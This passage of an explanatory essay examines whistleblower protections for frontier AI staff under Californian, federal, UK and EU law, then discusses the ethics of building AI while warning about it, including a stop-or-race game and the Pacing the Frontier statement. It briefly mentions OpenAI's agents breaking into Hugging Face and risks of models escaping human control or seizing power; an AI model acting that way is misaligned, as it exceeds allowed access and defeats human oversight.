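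Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, stress that the law also helps every employee, because it creates new duties for developers. Breaking one of these duties is illegal, so any employee can report it under section 1102.5. The most useful duty is probably the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In Bullock and Arnold's imagined example, the company publicly misdescribed its tests. If SB 53 covered the company and the risk met its definition, even a pretraining researcher could now report the lie. She would still have no clear protection for reporting the danger if the company had stayed silent about it or told the truth.

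### Securities law and labour law

American securities law has a tougher rule against gagging whistleblowers, though it covers a narrow subject. Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement, or threatening to, can break the rule. The SEC can act on an agreement's wording alone, without finding an employee who stayed silent because of it, and has used the rule against both private and listed companies.

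OpenAI whistleblowers invoked this rule in a July 2024 complaint to the SEC about the company's agreements with staff. They alleged that the agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations, required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and made them waive SEC whistleblower rewards. The agency had paid more than $2.2 billion in such rewards to 444 people since 2012, according to Bullock and Arnold's June 2025 article. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process.

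If the allegations were right, OpenAI's agreements were unlawful regardless of how risky AI is. But the rule would have protected only reports about securities. A safety problem can become a securities matter if a company misleads investors about it. Otherwise, a dangerous model is not a matter for the SEC.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also protects staff at listed companies such as Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. It forbids these companies to retaliate against employees who report several kinds of fraud or violations of SEC rules. According to the National Law Review, an employee can take her case to a federal jury even if she has signed an agreement not to. The Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that the act also protects employees of a listed company's contractors. But this act too is about fraud, and doesn't cover warnings about dangerous products as such.

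Labour law comes closer to protecting ordinary criticism. The National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector employees in the United States the right to act together over their pay and conditions, whether or not they have a union. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, ruled that a Michigan hospital, McLaren Macomb, had broken the law merely by offering severance agreements with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms to eleven workers it was laying off. The board reasoned that the workers would have had to give up rights under the act to get severance pay.

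This ruling would help AI staff who wanted to complain together about their contracts. It would help less with a warning that a model could cause a pandemic, which isn't really a complaint about working conditions. The act also excludes supervisors, which might rule out researchers who lead teams, such as Hubinger and Marks. The board also tends to change its position when its membership changes. The 2023 decision overturned one from 2020 that was more favorable to employers.

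California adds two protections that can cover public speech. A non-disparagement term cannot legally stop an employee from talking about unlawful acts in the workplace. The state also bars employers from controlling their employees' political activities, which might protect a researcher who campaigned for a law to slow AI down. Neither protection would allow her to publish a confidential test result.

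### Britain and the European Union

Maya would be better protected in London, at least on paper. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects a worker who reasonably believes that her disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger, including that the health or safety of any individual "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". The danger needn't be illegal or threaten 50 people.

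The word "likely" could cause problems for people whose fears resemble Hubinger's. In *Kraus v Penna*, a case about a suspected breach of a legal obligation, an appeal tribunal held that "likely" meant probable, so a risk alone was not enough. If a tribunal read the health and safety provision the same way, a researcher who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% might not be protected. Her lawyer could answer that a person exposed to a 10% chance of death is already in danger, as is an employee made to work beside an unguarded machine. This seems the better reading, since safety law would be of little use if it ignored every accident that was less likely than not. Staff can't be certain that a tribunal would accept it.

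A British worker can take her concern to her employer, to a lawyer or to a "prescribed person", usually a regulator whose remit covers the problem. No prescribed regulator deals mainly with AI catastrophes, so she might have to argue that a general safety regulator's responsibility for dangers to the public extends to an AI model.

She can also go to a journalist in some circumstances, which is the biggest difference from American law. She must reasonably believe that her information is substantially true, not be acting for personal gain, and be acting reasonably in all the circumstances. She must also meet one further condition, such as having already told her employer or a regulator substantially the same thing, or reasonably believing that her employer would punish her if she went to it first. If the danger is exceptionally serious, she doesn't have to meet this further condition, but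 going to the journalist must still be reasonable.

If an employee is dismissed for making a protected disclosure, the dismissal is automatically unfair and her compensation is uncapped. Any agreement, including Google DeepMind's clause, is void to the extent that it would prevent such a disclosure. But only a disclosure of information qualifies, and an opinion with little factual content usually doesn't. Liguori's view that Google was wrong to sign Project Nimbus may therefore have been criticism that the clause could lawfully restrict, while a report of a dangerous test would have been protected.

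European Union law protects reports that a company has broken the rules. In practice it may cover many of the same dangers as British law, despite looking narrower, because the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to public health and safety. A developer that knew its model could help to make a virus and did nothing would probably be in breach, so the law would protect people who reported it.

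The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's AI Office had already opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025, so for several months staff could report to it without specific protection. The directive covers employees, contractors, volunteers, shareholders and people who work for a company's suppliers. It can also protect a whistleblower's relatives, and the organisation she works for, if they suffer because of her report. She needs reasonable grounds to believe what she reports, and she may report a breach that hasn't happened yet but is very likely to. Contracts can't waive these rights.

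She can also go public if she has told the authorities and they have taken no appropriate action within the time the directive allows, normally three months. She needn't wait if she reasonably believes the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. If her employer punishes her, the employer has to prove it had another reason.

But each member state applies the directive through its own law and courts. It protects a researcher in Paris but may be almost useless to her colleague in San Francisco, even if both report the same model to the same office in Brussels. Since most of the work happens in the United States, a good European law leaves many of the people with the best information no better protected.

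### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill before the US Congress, would give American staff a standard closer to the British one. Both the Senate version, S.1792, and the House version, H.R.3460, have sponsors from both parties. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors at companies of any size and in any state.

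They could report a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to involve a minimum number of deaths. The bill would separately protect reports of security weaknesses that might let someone steal a state-of-the-art model. Reports could go to a regulator, the attorney general, a member of Congress or someone in authority at the company.

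A person who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, and could take the case to a federal jury if the department had not decided it within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and damages that included her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights, and her employer could not force her into private arbitration first.

AIWI backs the bill, but its July 2026 analysis, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), found serious gaps in it. The most interesting objection is to the bill's wording about failing to respond appropriately. Federal employees are already protected when they report a substantial and specific danger, without also having to show that anyone responded badly to it. Gitau and colleagues fear that a company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response, however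 feeble.

This may exaggerate the problem a little. The bill protects reports of conduct that a person "reasonably believes" to be a violation, so she wouldn't have to prove that the response was inadequate, but she would need some reason to think so. A junior engineer who finds a danger may not know what the directors are doing about it. She is the sort of person the bill should encourage to report early, and removing the words would do little harm.

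According to the analysis, some of the best-placed witnesses would also lack protection. AI companies often let outside organisations test a model before release, sometimes through an unpaid partnership. An evaluator at such an organisation might see that the company had published only the flattering results. She is neither the company's employee nor its contractor, so on a plain reading the bill would not protect her if the company cut off her access or told others not to work with her.

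Other gaps come from how AI companies pay and recruit. Median pay for engineers at Anthropic is about $557,000 a year, according to self-reported figures, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. The bill provides for double back pay but does not specify whether this includes shares that an employee would have earned had she kept her job, and courts have not settled the question. Many staff also need their employer's sponsorship to stay in the United States. An engineer on such a visa could lose her right to live in the country along with her job, and winning a lawsuit two years later might not restore it.

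SB 53 is stronger than the federal bill in two respects. It lets a judge intervene while a case is running, and it forbids companies from making gagging contracts. The federal bill would make such a contract unenforceable against a protected report, but a company could still ask people to sign it. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to copy the SEC's rule and ban the wording itself, because even an unenforceable clause can deter people from reporting.

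The bill wouldn't protect anyone who went to the press. Two AIWI publications from July 2026 differ on whether it should. An analysis by Gitau and three colleagues, including Ganz and Koch, recommends protecting public disclosure if official channels have failed, if using them would be futile, or if the danger is imminent and serious. Ganz and Koch's best-practice guide advises against such protection because it is "unprecedented in the US".

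Telling a journalist can already be legitimate whistleblowing under American law. Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that the government was about to remove marshals from some long flights despite a hijacking threat. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the law protecting federal employees could cover what he had done. Extending this protection to private companies would be a large step, and the bill might lose some support in Congress as a result.

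In May 2026, the legislation tracker BillTrack50 still listed the last action on the bill, S.1792, as its referral to a committee a year earlier. In June, Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In August, Sayidali and colleagues described the amendment as the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

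### Could federal law weaken state protections?

S.1792 contains nothing that would override state law, so a Californian could use whichever protection suited her case. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June 2026, is a larger threat to state law. It would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes the affected laws more narrowly, as state laws on AI development, and reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

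SB 53 is an obvious candidate for such a freeze. Unless the final text exempted its whistleblower section, covered employees could lose their right to report catastrophic risks to the attorney general. Section 1102.5 looks safer because it is a general employment law that doesn't mention AI. But it protects reports of lawbreaking, and a developer can't break a duty that Congress has suspended. A pretraining researcher might therefore lose her protection for reporting a false safety statement, even if Section 1102.5 itself were unchanged.

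The draft has its own whistleblower protections, which Sayidali and colleagues consider weaker than those in S.1792. Some of its other ideas reappeared in July in a separate House bill, which proposes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). If Congress passed such duties together with S.1792, staff nationwide would have new federal violations to report and protection for reporting them. If it passed only the freeze, Californians would be worse off than they are now.

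### One danger, three people

In a hypothetical case, a large Californian developer finds that its new model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, and decides to release the model with a weak filter. The developer has broken no Californian or federal law so far and has said nothing false in public. A pretraining researcher, a risk manager and an outside evaluator all know about the danger and the planned release, and reasonably believe that thousands of people could die. The evaluator works for a separate organisation that tests models without payment. Each tells a regulator, and later a journalist. The last two rows of the table show what would happen if they worked in London or Paris instead.

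| Law | Researcher tells a regulator | Risk manager tells a regulator | Evaluator tells a regulator | Any of them then tells a journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Not protected: no law has been broken | Not protected, for the same reason | Not protected, for the same reason | Not protected |
| California's SB 53 | Probably not protected: such risks aren't her job | Protected | Not protected: she isn't the developer's employee | Not protected |
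| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed | Protected if she reasonably thinks the company's response inadequate | Protected on the same condition | Protected against her own employer, but probably not against the developer | Not protected |
| UK law, in London | Protected if the regulator's remit covers the danger | Protected on the same condition | Protected against her own employer, but generally not against the developer | Protected if going public is reasonable and she meets the other conditions |
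| EU law, in Paris | Protected if she reasonably believes a breach of the AI Act has happened or is very likely | Protected on the same condition | Protected on the same condition, including against the developer | Protected if the authorities fail to act in time, or the danger is imminent |

Neither of the state's two statutes would protect the Californian researcher even if she told only her own manager, because the danger breaks no law and managing it isn't her job. Most companies would never fire someone for that, and many would thank her. But if hers fired her, she would have to hope that a court found the dismissal contrary to public policy.

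She would have more legal protection if the company publicly denied the danger. Suppose it announced that the model could give no useful help with biological weapons. If SB 53 covered the company, this would probably be an unlawful false statement, and she could report it to the attorney general under section 1102.5. To show that the statement was false, she would have to explain what the model could do, so the attorney general would learn of the danger. The evaluator would still have no protection against the developer, even though she might have run the test.

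Telling a journalist could also weaken the protection the risk manager already had. Suppose she reports the danger to the attorney general in March, speaks to a newspaper in May and loses her job in June. The company cannot legally fire her for the report, but it can argue that it fired her for speaking to the newspaper, which broke her NDA and was not protected. It would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, and a published article naming her would help it do so. In London or Paris, her March report would help her, because reporting to the authorities first is one way to gain protection for going public.

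## Is it inconsistent to build a system and ask to warn about it?

If the risk manager in that example sued her company for firing her, the court would not care whether she should have taken the job, but her critics do. They often call people like her "inconsistent", which can mean holding contradictory beliefs, acting against one's own judgment, or being a hypocrite.

Tom, an invented colleague of Maya's, trains large models and thinks there is a 10% chance that one of the company's future models will escape human control. If he also believes those models are certain to stay under control, his beliefs contradict each other.

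Tom acts against his own judgment if he has thought the matter through, concluded that he ought to resign, and still stays because he likes the pay and his colleagues. Philosophers call this akrasia, or weakness of will. Tom's beliefs may all be true even though he fails to act on them.

Hypocrisy usually involves holding other people to a standard you don't apply to yourself. Tom is a hypocrite if he condemns a rival's engineers for reckless training runs but excuses his own.

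The person accused of inconsistency usually thinks AI may be catastrophic, helps to build it and wants to be free to warn about it. Those facts alone don't establish any of these faults. A critic also has to know what else the person believes.

### Which beliefs fit together?

Tom can build AI and warn about it without contradicting himself or acting against his judgment if he holds any of these views:

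- AI may be catastrophic, but his own work makes a catastrophe less likely. Marks gives this reason for staying at Anthropic, though it comes more easily to a safety researcher than to someone in Tom's job.
- The danger depends mainly on how companies build AI, and warning people is part of building it well. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.
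- He doesn't know whether the danger justifies slowing down, but he wants society to be able to slow down if it does.
- Everyone should slow down or stop, but nobody would be any safer if he or his company stopped alone.

Some of these beliefs may be false. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that careful work can make the risks small. That is a serious objection to his view of AI, but he could be badly wrong about AI without being inconsistent.

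Other beliefs don't fit with Tom's job. Suppose he thinks nobody should ever help with something that has a 10% chance of killing everyone. He should then resign, whatever his company's rivals do. He also contradicts himself if he tells his friends that leaving would be pointless because a replacement would do exactly the same work, but tells himself that he stays because his care makes the models safer. Whether a replacement really would do the same work is a separate question. Some beliefs would justify building the system but not warning about it, such as the belief that public alarm would only make governments race harder.

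Being consistent is not enough to justify Tom's work, however. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that people helping to build something that might kill everyone need "a damn good reason" to carry on. This objection applies even if Tom is consistent. It puts the burden of proof on him, which seems right given what is at stake. Being unsure whether the danger is serious is a poor reason for someone whose own estimate is 10%. The belief that stopping alone would achieve nothing is a better reason, if it is true.

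### Wanting everyone to stop

A fisherman can campaign for a limit on everyone's catch and keep fishing until there is one. If he stopped alone, he would lose his income and the other boats would take the fish. Many AI staff reason about their companies in the same way, and so do some outsiders. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that his first choice is a pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies that take alignment most seriously.

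Alexander opposes a strategy he calls SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". If no pause can be agreed, he wants to keep open an option that Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, describes as letting the more careful companies build powerful AI as fast as they can, so that they have time to make it safer before rivals catch up. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that this is functionally the same as a plan to dominate the world's AI.

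Alexander's ranking is consistent, but the fisherman's argument supports only part of it. Even if stopping alone achieves nothing, it doesn't follow that a company should go as fast as it can. And whether stopping alone achieves anything depends on how rivals would respond.

In a simple game, two companies, Alpha and Beta, each choose whether to stop or race. The numbers measure how good each result is for the two companies, with Alpha's first.

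| | Beta stops | Beta races |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha stops | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Alpha races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Beta stops, Alpha gets 4 by racing and 3 by stopping. If Beta races, Alpha gets 1 by racing and 0 by stopping. Alpha therefore does better by racing whatever Beta does, and the same is true of Beta. So both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the term Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used for the AI race.

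Reassurance doesn't help in this game, because Alpha would race even if it were certain that Beta was about to stop. A public warning can help only by changing the payoffs. Suppose Tom's warning alarms enough voters that the government imposes a penalty worth 2 points on any company that races. Racing alone now brings 2 instead of 4, and racing together brings −1 instead of 1, so each company does better by stopping, whatever the other does.

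But the 4 in the table is hard to square with what AI staff fear. It treats racing alone as the best possible result, when a company that builds something it can't control may kill its own staff along with everyone else. Suppose both companies come to accept this, and value racing alone at 2:

| | Beta stops | Beta races |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha stops | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Alpha races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

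Alpha now prefers to stop if Beta stops, and to race if Beta races. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Alpha will stop if it thinks the chance that Beta will stop is above 50%, and race if it thinks the chance is lower. At 40%, for example, stopping is worth 1.2 on average and racing is worth 1.4. At 60%, stopping is worth 1.8 and racing 1.6.

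Warnings can do much more here. They may have turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game by persuading the companies that winning alone isn't worth much. They can also push expectations past the tipping point. When hundreds of Beta's staff say openly that they want to slow down, Alpha has more reason to think Beta would, and Beta knows Alpha has heard them.

Staff who are free to speak can also expose a company that promises to stop and then trains in secret. Alpha needs this protection because Beta would promise to stop even if it planned to race, since it gains if Alpha believes the promise. A right to warn would make such promises easier to trust, so people who want a coordinated stop have a good reason to ask for that right while they are still building.

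Anthropic's stated preferences fit the assurance game. In an essay on self-improving AI, quoted by Lawfare, the company said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. However, in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he did not think it was a genuine call to slow down.

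If Anthropic's rivals have the same preferences, the case against stopping alone becomes much weaker. In the assurance game, a company that sees its rival stop does best by stopping too. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), by the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, proposes that one company stop its capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and start again if nobody follows. Such a pause might end the race if the companies are in an assurance game, but the company that paused would lose some of its lead if they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

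Irving also doubts that the game theory is as simple as people suggest. A company that pauses conditionally has to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals are responding, and companies seldom act on such evidence. The real race also has more than two players, and one that prefers to race alone could lead the rest to resume racing.

### The Pacing the Frontier statement

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand staff of frontier AI developers published a version of the coordination argument under their own names. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that AI could make the future dramatically better, but that this isn't guaranteed. It says that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that there is a real risk AI capabilities will then grow faster than people can understand or control. Society may therefore need the option to buy time to deal with new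 risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. But according to the statement, every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the tools to coordinate a slowdown.

The statement asks only that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying "they don't want a pause". He thought they wanted to be able to pause later.

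The number of signatories grew quickly. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 on the day of publication. Semafor reported 1,224 soon afterwards, and Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) gave 1,273 on 30 July. Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition* (2026) put the number at more than 1,300 by 4 August.

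Almost half of the early signatories worked at Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the names with staff numbers on LinkedIn and found that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed on the first day, against 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. Most staff had not signed, though many may not have had a chance to consider the letter by then.

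A larger share of senior people signed. From Anthropic they included Amodei and his co-founders Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Benjamin Mann and Chris Olah. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed, as did Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, and Google's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed, according to Semafor. In a Wall Street Journal article, Zuckerberg opposed leaving superintelligence in the hands of a small number of organisations and expressed surprise at how much of the debate was about doom.

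The signatories' personal comments express very different beliefs. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" that nobody was willing to leave unilaterally, and wrote that to survive, people must coordinate to slow it down. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development. His colleague Dean Ball did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it would be negligent not to plan for one. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, was "not in favor of stopping".

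Neel Nanda, who had signed the Right to Warn letter, wrote that having the option to change pace was "obviously good". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped the statement would create common knowledge that coordination might be needed, which is what the players in an assurance game lack. He also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

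Geoff Penington of OpenAI came closest to admitting a conflict between his beliefs and his job. He wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, but now "kind of" wished they were harder.

Ball can consistently sign the statement and keep building, because he hasn't concluded that anyone should slow down. Gao has concluded that, so he needs the coordination argument. The wording suits both of them, which is why Nate Soares thought it was too soft. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause extinction. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or an overwhelming chance of disaster, the authorities would close it at once. He wanted the statement to include an option to "stop". Mowshowitz preferred Soares's version but thought it would have lost many signatures.

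### What the chief executives could do alone

Gao cannot decide how fast OpenAI trains its models. Amodei has far more control over Anthropic, which raises the question of why he needs Washington's help to slow it down. In September 2026 he went further than the statement and wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve AI. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, supported him within hours. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, then dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

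Critics who want more regulation made a similar objection. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wrote that Amodei was very concerned about AI but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO", the company's planned sale of shares to the public. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), by five legislators, also called on the companies to negotiate a pacing framework immediately and let third parties verify it.

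The companies have a partial answer to the legislators. Amodei (2026) points out in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some useful kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. Penington mentioned antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

They mainly answer by pointing to rivals. Amodei argues that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will overtake them and endanger national security. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying "We can't pause" because China wouldn't, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

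Amodei's argument limits how far a company should slow down, but it still allows some slowing down. If Anthropic is four months ahead of its nearest rival, it can spend three of those months on safety and still be ahead. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and still released GPT-6 Astra, a large advance, by September.

Anthropic has also taken some steps alone. It has given outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. In November it announced a six-week delay to a pretraining run and, as an experiment, a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for AI research. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it as progress accelerated. It estimates that the pretraining delay would set back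 dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thought this was a slight underestimate. His group, the AI Futures Project, would rather pause AI research as soon as possible, try hard to negotiate with China, and resume slowly only if negotiations fail.

Amodei can slow his company down, and he has done so a little. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", so he isn't claiming to be trapped in work he would like to abandon. The coordination argument supports only "infeasible". He considers a pause undesirable because of AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely, so his critics have to dispute those reasons.

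Lobbying is a better test of whether a company means what it says, because the company has less excuse to oppose a law that also binds its competitors. Alex Bores, one of the five legislators, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. OpenAI might prefer one federal law to many state laws, or think a particular bill was badly written. But the charge of hypocrisy is fair if OpenAI publicly asks for restraint while privately fighting reasonable versions of it.

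### Hypocrisy and the standing to blame

Suppose Tom really is a hypocrite. He tells a journalist that Beta's engineers are reckless, while he does the same work and sees nothing wrong with it. The engineers might answer, "Who are you to talk?" They would be challenging Tom's standing to blame them, without denying that they are reckless.

The philosopher R. Jay Wallace gave an influential explanation of this reply in *Hypocrisy, Moral Address, and the Equal Standing of Persons* (2010). He argued that people who blame others commit themselves to examining their own conduct. Everyone has an interest in avoiding blame because it is unpleasant. A hypocrite protects his own interest while ignoring other people's, so he treats himself as more important than they are. Kyle Fritz and Daniel Miller argued in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame* (2018) that the right to blame rests on the moral equality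 of persons, and that a hypocrite forfeits this right because his double standard rejects that equality.

On either account, Tom could regain his standing by including himself. Saying "Beta's engineers and I are all doing something reckless" would be uncomfortable and would raise the question of why he doesn't stop, but it wouldn't apply a double standard. Hubinger and Marks did something close to this when they wrote that their own employer, like the industry, lacked a solution, although neither said he was personally doing wrong.

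Other philosophers doubt that hypocrites lose their standing to blame. Macalester Bell argued in *The Standing to Blame: A Critique* (2013) that blame can teach people, motivate them to change, and defend a moral standard, even when it comes from a hypocrite. The hypocrite is still at fault for his hypocrisy, but the person he blames may deserve the criticism and ought to listen to it. Daniela Dover, in *The Walk and the Talk* (2019), questioned the assumption that criticism is mainly a way to punish or instruct people. Two people with the same fault may be able to work out together what is wrong with it, even if neither is better than the other.

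The right to warn doesn't depend on how this argument is settled, because a warning need not blame anyone. Maya's report that a model gave useful help with a virus in three trials out of ten is a claim about the model, and it is true or false regardless of what she has done. A lorry driver who speeds through a junction every day can truthfully tell the council that the junction is dangerous, and because he speeds there, he may know this better than anyone.

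A speaker's conduct can still affect how much people should believe a warning that rests only on the speaker's word. If a man shouts that the building is on fire and then goes back to his desk, his colleagues may reasonably wonder whether he means it.

Tom can also lose the standing to blame without losing the right to inform. On Wallace's account, Tom shouldn't condemn Beta's engineers because that would be unfair to them. But telling the public about a failed safety test wouldn't be unfair to anyone. The people who might die if the model is dangerous have done nothing to lose their claim to know about the test, and silencing Tom for his hypocrisy would mostly hurt them. The fifth premise in the charge of inconsistency therefore fails. Even if Tom ought to stop building, he can have a good claim to protection, because many of the interests it protects are other people's.

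Competition law already works on this principle. Companies fix prices in secret, so the best witnesses are usually participants. American and European authorities can therefore give immunity to the first cartel member that reports the cartel, even if it was fixing prices until that week, though they expect it to leave the cartel afterwards. A right to warn would demand less of Tom, since he could report a danger and keep his job. But it would protect him only from punishment for the report, and people could still say he should stop building the models.

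## Does quitting change anything if someone else takes the job?

When critics tell Tom to stop building the models, he can reply that plenty of people want his job. If he resigned, someone else would soon be training the same models and the world would be no safer. Whether he is right depends on his replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work if he left.

### The weapons scientist and the charity worker

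In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed a scientist who gives the same reply to defend taking a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits it would be better if his country did no such research, but points out, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Most people wouldn't accept this excuse from a hired killer, who could also say someone else would take the contract. But Glover thought the excuse was hard to refute for anyone who judges actions by their consequences, as he did, because the consequences seem to be the same either way.

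Glover began with a related excuse, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. He imagined a hundred armed bandits who raid a village, each stealing one villager's lunch of 100 beans. They feel guilty, so on their next raid each bandit takes one bean from every plate, which still gives him 100 beans. Nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit decides that he has done no harm, though the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover concluded that when many tiny acts add up to a noticeable harm, each person has done a share of it.

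So Tom can't excuse himself by saying he is only one engineer among many. Suppose 1,000 engineers together raise the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. Tom's share is one chance in 100,000. With about 8 billion people alive, that amounts to 80,000 expected deaths.

But the bean example doesn't settle whether Tom should resign, because Glover's bandits had no substitutes. If another bandit had been ready to replace anyone who stayed at home, the villagers would have lost the same beans either way. When someone else would take the job, Glover looked at side effects. A scientist who turns down the weapons job can do something useful instead. His refusal may make his colleagues think less of weapons research, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Some effects also reinforce themselves, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. Glover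 called these spirals. A resignation could start one at an AI company if it led a few colleagues to leave and their departures unsettled others.

Glover accepted that side effects might favour taking the job if the scientist had no influence, a large family to support and almost no chance of other work. Few pretraining engineers are that short of options, but many are obscure, and most resignations probably attract little notice outside the company.

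William MacAskill, another philosopher, based career advice on replaceability. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) describes Sophie, who could save ten lives a week by working for a charity. If she turned the job down, the charity might hire someone slightly worse who saved nine, so taking it would save only one extra life a week. MacAskill applied the same reasoning to harmful jobs. If Sophie worked as an engineer for a petrochemical company and gave away much of her pay, the company would probably emit no more carbon dioxide than it would with someone else in her job. Her donations would then help people without leaving anyone worse off.

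This argument is strongest if Sophie does no more harm than her replacement would. MacAskill's real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis less efficiently than another manager would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews.

Tom can't easily meet this condition, because his company probably hired him thinking he would do the job better than the next applicant. The good Sophie does at her charity is however much better she does the job than her replacement would, but in a job that adds to a danger, that difference is the harm. Tom could copy Schindler and work badly on purpose. But he would have to deceive his colleagues every day, and Glover warned that this habit can spread to the rest of a person's life. A badly trained model may also be no safer than a well-trained one.

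MacAskill also thought a worker could be justified in doing more harm than her replacement would if her donations did far more good. A reply from Oxford's Uehiro Centre quotes a Wall Street veteran who thought the people who packaged mortgages into securities would have to give away "more than they have ever made" to undo the harm they had caused. Donations would be even less able to make up for extinction, because nobody would be left to receive them.

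### Why Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, where he wrote about the risk that AI might seize power. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help write the document that describes how Claude should think and behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) estimated a double-digit percentage chance that companies like Anthropic will destroy humanity's entire future.

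He added that Anthropic might cause the catastrophe, that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that a wiser world wouldn't allow any of them to build it yet. He thinks the medical and economic benefits don't currently justify the risk. The only viable justification he sees for trying is that someone else may build it anyway, which is the weapons scientist's argument applied to a whole company.

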